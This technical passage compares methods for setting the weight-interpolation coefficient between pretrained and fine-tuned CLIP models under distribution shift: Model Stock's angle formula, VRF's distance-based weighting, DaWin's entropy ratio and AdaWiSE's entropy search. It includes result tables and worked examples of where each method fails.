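In this case the researchers had identified the cause of the errors and reproduced it. They also used the synthetic images both for fine-tuning and for choosing α, so the result can't be credited to the choice of α alone. Blurring images to prepare for an unknown deployment site is a much weaker use of the same idea. Comparing the two endpoints on corrupted data first can show whether a full sweep is worth running. If the gap between them is about the same as on clean reference images, the sweep will select about the same α.

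## Setting the coefficient from the weights or from incoming inputs

Tuning on substitute shifts produces a single α, chosen before the target's inputs arrive. Some rules don't require tuning α in advance. One calculates it from the weights of two fine-tuned models, without any evaluation. The others use the target's inputs, once they arrive, to set how much to rely on the fine-tuned model.

### The angle between two fine-tuned models

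Jang, Yun and Han (2024), in *Model Stock*, fine-tune the same pretrained model twice, with the same settings but different random seeds. The seed determines details such as the order of the training images. They average the two fine-tuned models and then interpolate between the pretrained model and that average. Each layer gets its own coefficient:

α = 2·cos θ / (1 + cos θ)

Here θ is the angle between the changes that the two runs made to the layer's pretrained weights. If θ is 60°, its cosine is 0.5 and α is 1/1.5, or 0.67. α is 0.93 at 30° and 0.30 at 80°.

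The formula treats each run's change as the sum of a shared part and a part that depends on the seed. Averaging infinitely many runs would leave only the shared part, and Jang and colleagues call the resulting weights the centre. They fine-tuned 50 copies of CLIP ViT-B/32 and found that, within a layer, all the changes had almost the same length ℓ, and the angle θ between any two was almost the same. It follows that the seed-dependent parts are at right angles to each other and to the shared part. The squared length is ℓ²·cos θ for the shared part and ℓ²·(1 − cos θ) for each seed-dependent part.

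Averaging two runs halves the second quantity, so the averaged change has a squared length of ℓ²·(1 + cos θ)/2. The formula for α is the shared part's fraction of that total. It gives the point closest to the centre on the line from the pretrained model to the average. For N runs it becomes

α = N·cos θ / (1 + (N − 1)·cos θ)

With a single run, α would be cos θ, but measuring θ takes a second run.

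The geometry has good support. Jang and colleagues found the same regularity with other architectures, optimizers and datasets, and in a model pretrained on ImageNet-21K instead of captions. The less certain step is from "closest to the centre" to "best". On ImageNet the two go together, since averaging more runs moves the weights closer to the centre and raises accuracy. The picture is different once the pretrained weights are part of the average. The table shows what happened when the researchers merged finished ViT-B/32 models:

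| Fine-tuned models | Shifts, plain average | ImageNet, with pretrained weights | Shifts, with pretrained weights | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47.8 | 80.3 | 50.4 | 7.62 |
| 3 | 48.2 | 80.4 | 50.2 | 6.49 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 80.5 | 49.8 | 5.16 |

With two models, mixing in pretrained weights raises accuracy by 2.6 points under distribution shift and by 0.1 on ImageNet. As the number of models (N) grows, the merged weights get closer to the centre, but accuracy under shift falls. The average of all 50 models, the closest available approximation to the centre, scores only 48.9% under shift. Accuracy probably falls because α rises with N (at 60°, from 0.67 with two models to 0.80 with four), so less of the pretrained model remains.

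The formula has no term for the target. It measures how repeatable fine-tuning was, which has more to do with the reference peak than with the peak for any shift. In this geometry, the squared distance from the centre to the two-run merged model is α/2 times the squared distance from the centre to a single fine-tuned model. The measured distances were 7.62 and 13.13, which gives a rough average α of about 0.67 across layers. For the slightly larger ViT-B/16, ImageNet accuracy peaked at coefficients of 0.65 to 0.75, and mean accuracy under shift peaked at 0.40.

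Jang and colleagues also conclude, from maps of the error around the centre, that no single ratio is best for every shift. For all five ImageNet shifts, the lowest error lay on the line between the pretrained model and the centre, but at different points along it. The best point for ImageNetV2 was close to ImageNet's, while ImageNet-A's was much closer to the pretrained model. Averaging several runs therefore gives a better path to interpolate along, but does not determine which point on it to use.

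The formula can move α in the wrong direction. The angle between runs shrinks as training continues, so the formula raises α. But once fine-tuning has gone past the best distance for a target, α should get smaller with further training.

Using a separate coefficient for each layer also matters. Bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output, had small angles and stayed close to their fine-tuned values, while attention layers kept more of their pretrained weights. When Jang and colleagues used one angle for the entire network, accuracy under distribution shift was 46.4%, compared with 48.8% for separate angles, and no better than ordinary fine-tuning. These runs merged the models after every epoch, the method's standard form. The formula is therefore a poor way to set a single α for a whole model.

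### Distance from the pretrained model's mistakes

Averaging two models' output probabilities instead of their weights has the same trade-off. For the ViT-B/16 ensemble of Zhu and colleagues, the best α was 0.5 on ImageNet and 0.3 under shift. Using 0.3 lost 3.6 points on ImageNet, and using 0.5 lost 1.6 points under shift. The best values were further apart with CIFAR-10 as the reference (0.7) and STL-10, another set of object photographs, as the shift (0.3).

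Their remedy, variance reduction fine-tuning (VRF), gives each input its own coefficient. It needs no further training, despite the name, and has three steps:

1. Run both models on the fine-tuning data and collect the examples that the pretrained model got wrong and the fine-tuned model got right. Store the feature vector that the fine-tuned model computes for each one.
2. For a new input, compute its feature vector and measure the distance d to its k-th nearest neighbour in this collection, where k is 0.1% of the collection's size.
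3. Average the two models' output probabilities, giving the fine-tuned model the weight ω(d).

The weight is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that falls from 1 to 0 as d grows:

ω(d) = 1 / (1 + exp((d − a)/b))

At d = a the two models get equal weight, and b controls how gradually the weight changes with distance. For ViT-B/32, Zhu and colleagues used a = 1.5 and b = 0.6, so the fine-tuned model gets a weight of 0.82 for an input at a distance of 0.6, and 0.46 for one at 1.6. The test images closest to the collection were mostly of species that are hard to tell apart, such as newts and butterflies, where fine-tuning had taught the model something new. The furthest were tattoos, cartoons and sketches. Since the largest distances were about 1.63, the pretrained model never gets much more than half the weight with these settings.

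The theory behind the method treats the two models' errors as independent random noise around the true probabilities. If the noise has variance V₀ for the pretrained model and V₁ for the fine-tuned one, the combined variance is smallest when the fine-tuned model's weight is V₀/(V₀ + V₁). For example, a pretrained model with three times the fine-tuned model's variance should get a quarter of the weight. Nobody can measure these variances for a new input, so the method uses the distance d instead. On ImageNet and all five shifts, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell relative to the pretrained model's as d increased, as the method requires.

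The collection has to contain only the pretrained model's mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues measured distance to the whole training set instead, the accuracy ratio first rose and then fell. Both models can correctly classify an image that closely resembles the training data, so closeness alone is a weak reason to prefer the fine-tuned model. Replacing the sigmoid with a hard switch between the models at a cut-off distance also did worse, with 58.4% accuracy on shifted data, the same as the pretrained model alone.

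The researchers tuned a and b on ImageNet validation data and used the shifts only for the final scores. Compared with averaging outputs at the α that validation selected, VRF raised mean shifted accuracy by 1.5 to 2.0 points across two CLIP models and two ways of fine-tuning, with ImageNet accuracy equal or up to 0.3 points higher. The gain over weight averaging is smaller, at 0.8 to 1.5 points, and ImageNet accuracy is 0.2 to 0.3 points lower. The table gives the results for the end-to-end ViT-B/16:

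| Method | ImageNet | Mean of five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Output averaging, validated α | 82.2 | 60.2 |
| Weight averaging, validated α | 82.5 | 60.6 |
| VRF, validated a and b | 82.3 | 61.8 |
| VRF, a and b tuned on each test set | 82.3 | 62.9 |
| Weight averaging, α = 0.6 | 82.4 | 61.9 |
| Weight averaging, α = 0.5 | 81.7 | 63.0 |

VRF matches output averaging's best ImageNet score and its best shifted score at the same time, which no single α does. But weight averaging at α = 0.6 matches VRF on both, and it runs one model instead of two. A tolerance rule with a margin of half a point would have picked 0.6 from the same ImageNet scores. VRF's gain is measured against an α chosen for ImageNet accuracy alone, and choosing a slightly smaller α achieves much of that gain.

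Tuning a and b on reference data still has the original problem in a milder form. The settings chosen by validation give 48.4% accuracy on ImageNet-A, while the best settings for that dataset give 51.4%. Lowering a from 1.5 to 1.4 raises mean accuracy on the shifted datasets by up to 0.4 points and lowers ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.1 points, so validating on ImageNet gives little reason to choose 1.4.

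### The ratio of entropies

VRF keeps both models and combines their answers. DaWin, the method of Oh and colleagues, averages the weights themselves, with a different α for each input. It needs no labelled examples to set α, only the two models' predicted probabilities for that input. Let H₀ and H₁ be the entropies of the pretrained and fine-tuned models' predictions, where lower entropy means a more confident prediction. Then

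α = exp(−H₁) / (exp(−H₀) + exp(−H₁))

Suppose there are three classes. The pretrained model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, for an entropy of 1.09, and the fine-tuned model gives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, for an entropy of 0.39. The exponentials of the negative entropies are 0.34 and 0.67, and α is the fine-tuned model's share of their sum, 0.67. If the two models were equally confident, α would be one half.

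The number of classes limits the range of α. With C classes, the exponential lies between 1/C and 1, so α lies between 1/(C + 1) and C/(C + 1). This hardly restricts α for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but with two classes α must lie between one third and two thirds. The formula therefore could not have given the best value, α = 1, on the two-class tumour dataset Camelyon.

Oh and colleagues were motivated by an experiment in which they used test labels to set α for each image, based on how much probability each model gave to the correct class. For ViT-B/32, mean accuracy over the five shifts reached 60.6%, compared with 55.0% for the best single α on each shift. Separate coefficients could therefore improve accuracy a lot, if something can substitute for the labels.

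Computing a separate set of weights for every input is expensive. Each image goes through the pretrained model, the fine-tuned model and then a newly averaged model. DaWin reduces the cost by grouping similar coefficients:

1. Compute α for every input in a batch or test set.
2. Fit a mixture of a few beta distributions, which are flexible curves for numbers between 0 and 1, to these values.
3. Assign each input to its most likely group, and replace its α with the group's mean.
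4. Average the weights once per group.

For example, if the group means were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, an input with an α of 0.47 would probably use the model at 0.5. Two to five groups were enough in the experiments. For ViT-B/32, grouping lowered accuracy on shifted data only from 54.41% to 54.36%, and fitting the groups on as few as 32 images worked almost as well. Each image still needs three passes, so DaWin takes about three times the computation and memory of a fixed α.

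Under shift, DaWin clearly beat weight averaging with an α validated on ImageNet:

| CLIP model | ImageNet, validated α | Shifts, validated α | ImageNet, DaWin | Shifts, DaWin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 79.1 | 51.0 | 78.7 | 54.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 83.5 | 64.2 | 83.4 | 66.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 87.3 | 73.2 | 86.9 | 76.0 |

The gain under shift is about 3 points for each model, for a loss of 0.1 to 0.4 on ImageNet. It is tempting to credit the entropies with all of this, but Oh and colleagues ran a revealing comparison in which they drew each image's α at random. The table gives the results for ViT-B/32:

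| How each image gets its α | ImageNet | Mean of five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.8, the validated value | 79.1 | 51.0 |
| At random, mean 0.8, standard deviation 0.1 | 79.1 | 51.1 |
| At random, mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.2 | 77.5 | 54.1 |
| From that image's entropies alone | 78.3 | 54.1 |
| From its entropies and the test set's averages | 78.7 | 54.4 |

Random coefficients around one half recover nearly all of the gain under shift, so most of that gain comes from using a smaller α than ImageNet validation selects, as a fixed default of 0.5 also would. Using the entropies mainly improves ImageNet accuracy, which is 0.8 points higher than with random coefficients at the same shifted accuracy of 54.1%. Oh and colleagues also plot DaWin above the whole curve of fixed coefficients from 0.1 to 0.9, so it offers a better trade-off than any single α, but the improvement is smaller than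 the headline comparison suggests.

DaWin's default, shown in the last row of the table, requires the entire unlabelled test set in advance because it adjusts every coefficient using both models' entropies over that set. A deployed system doesn't have future inputs, but it can skip the adjustment and lose about 0.1 to 0.3 points under shift.

DaWin also uses labelled reference data. Neural networks are often overconfident, so Oh and colleagues first apply temperature scaling, which divides a model's class scores by a constant to make its confidence match its accuracy on validation data. Without this step, ViT-B/32's accuracy fell from 78.7% to 76.6% on ImageNet and from 54.4% to 54.0% on shifted data.

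### Searching for α while the model is running

AdaWiSE (2024), Döbler's method for finding the α with the lowest prediction entropy on incoming data, uses Bayesian optimisation. In outline, this search measures the entropy at a few values of α and fits a curve to the results, along with an estimate of how uncertain the curve is at each point. It then tries a value of α where the curve is low or very uncertain. Each trial requires averaging the weights again and running the model on some inputs, so a search that needs few trials is a sensible choice.

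Adapting this way could suit a stream of inputs that changes gradually, such as a camera feed as night falls, but α can adjust only after some inputs from the new conditions have arrived. Very few inputs at a time give a noisy entropy estimate, while using many makes α lag behind the change.

There is some evidence that minimising entropy can give good coefficients. On ImageNet and all five shifts, Oh and colleagues found that some interpolated model had lower average entropy than either endpoint, so a search for the lowest entropy would not simply choose an endpoint. They also report results for AdaMerging, an earlier method that learns coefficients by minimising entropy on unlabelled test inputs. It combines eight models, each fine-tuned for a different task such as reading digits or recognising traffic signs. Its mean accuracy across the tasks was 80.0%, against 65.9% for a plain average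 of the models. But merging models for different tasks is easier in one respect, because a model trained on traffic signs is likely to be much more confident about them than one trained on textures.

Choosing α by minimizing entropy works only if the entropy minimum is close to the accuracy maximum, and nothing guarantees that. Suppose fine-tuning only doubled every class score. All the models on the path would make the same predictions, but the fine-tuned model would have lower entropy (0.37 instead of 0.58 for two classes whose original scores differ by 1). The search would therefore choose α = 1 without gaining any accuracy. It could still choose α = 1 if the fine-tuned model were slightly less accurate on the target. Temperature scaling at the endpoints would fix the problem in this simple case, but it doesn't ensure that the models between them are well calibrated on a new kind of input.

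### When the wrong model is the confident one

DaWin and AdaWiSE both assume that confidence predicts correctness on inputs unlike the reference data. A full test of this would use only inputs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Oh and colleagues come close to such a test with a rule that uses whichever model has the lower entropy. For ViT-B/32, the rule scored 52.9% under shift, while picking one of the two models at random would average 47.8%. So, at least on the ImageNet shifts, the more confident model was right more often than a randomly chosen one. This fits Wortsman and colleagues' earlier finding that the pretrained model was more confident on most of those shifts.

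Comparing two models' confidence seems to work better than judging one model alone. Zhu and colleagues tried a rule that uses the fine-tuned ViT-B/16 when its highest class probability passes a threshold and the pretrained model otherwise. They set the threshold so that 95% of reference images would go to the fine-tuned model. The rule's accuracy on shifted images was 57.3%, compared with 58.4% for the pretrained model alone. A threshold that low also sends many shifted images to the fine-tuned model, even when the pretrained model is more confident about them.

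The assumption is least reliable when a model is wrong. Oh and colleagues found that entropy was closely related to the loss computed from the correct labels when a model was right, but only weakly related, or not at all, when it was wrong. On ImageNet Sketch and ObjectNet, the entropy-based coefficients differed considerably from the label-based ones on images that the pretrained model got right and the fine-tuned model got wrong, which are the images where α most needs to be low. The paper proves that DaWin favours the correct model, but the proof assumes that the correct model has the lower entropy, so it does not support that assumption.

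A small example shows how the rule can turn a right answer into a wrong one. It averages output probabilities, which is easier to follow than averaging weights and is another use of the coefficients that Oh and colleagues tested. There are five classes, and the first is correct:

| | Class 1 (correct) | Class 2 | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
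| Fine-tuned model | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Average at α = 0.5 | **0.45** | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Average at the entropy-based α of 0.65 | 0.41 | **0.49** | 0.04 |

The fine-tuned model assigns little or no probability to three classes, so its entropy is 0.61, compared with 1.23 for the pretrained model. The formula uses low entropy as a measure of expertise, so it raises α to 0.65, and the resulting prediction is wrong. A fixed coefficient of 0.5 gives the correct prediction.

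Shortcuts could produce such errors systematically. A fine-tuned model that recognises cows by the grass may confidently classify a camel in a meadow as a cow, and DaWin would then increase that model's weight. VRF's distance measure may not prevent this. If the pretrained model had misclassified many of the training cows, VRF's collection would contain many images with grass, and the camel's feature vector could lie close to them. VRF would then also rely more on the fine-tuned model because of the grass.

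A practitioner can check for this before deployment by taking labelled data from substitute shifts and looking at the inputs that exactly one of the two models classifies correctly. If the correct model is usually the more confident one, entropy is a reasonable guide on that shift. The same test works for VRF with distance in place of confidence. However, passing the test on sketches gives little evidence about failures caused by a shortcut that every sketch preserves.
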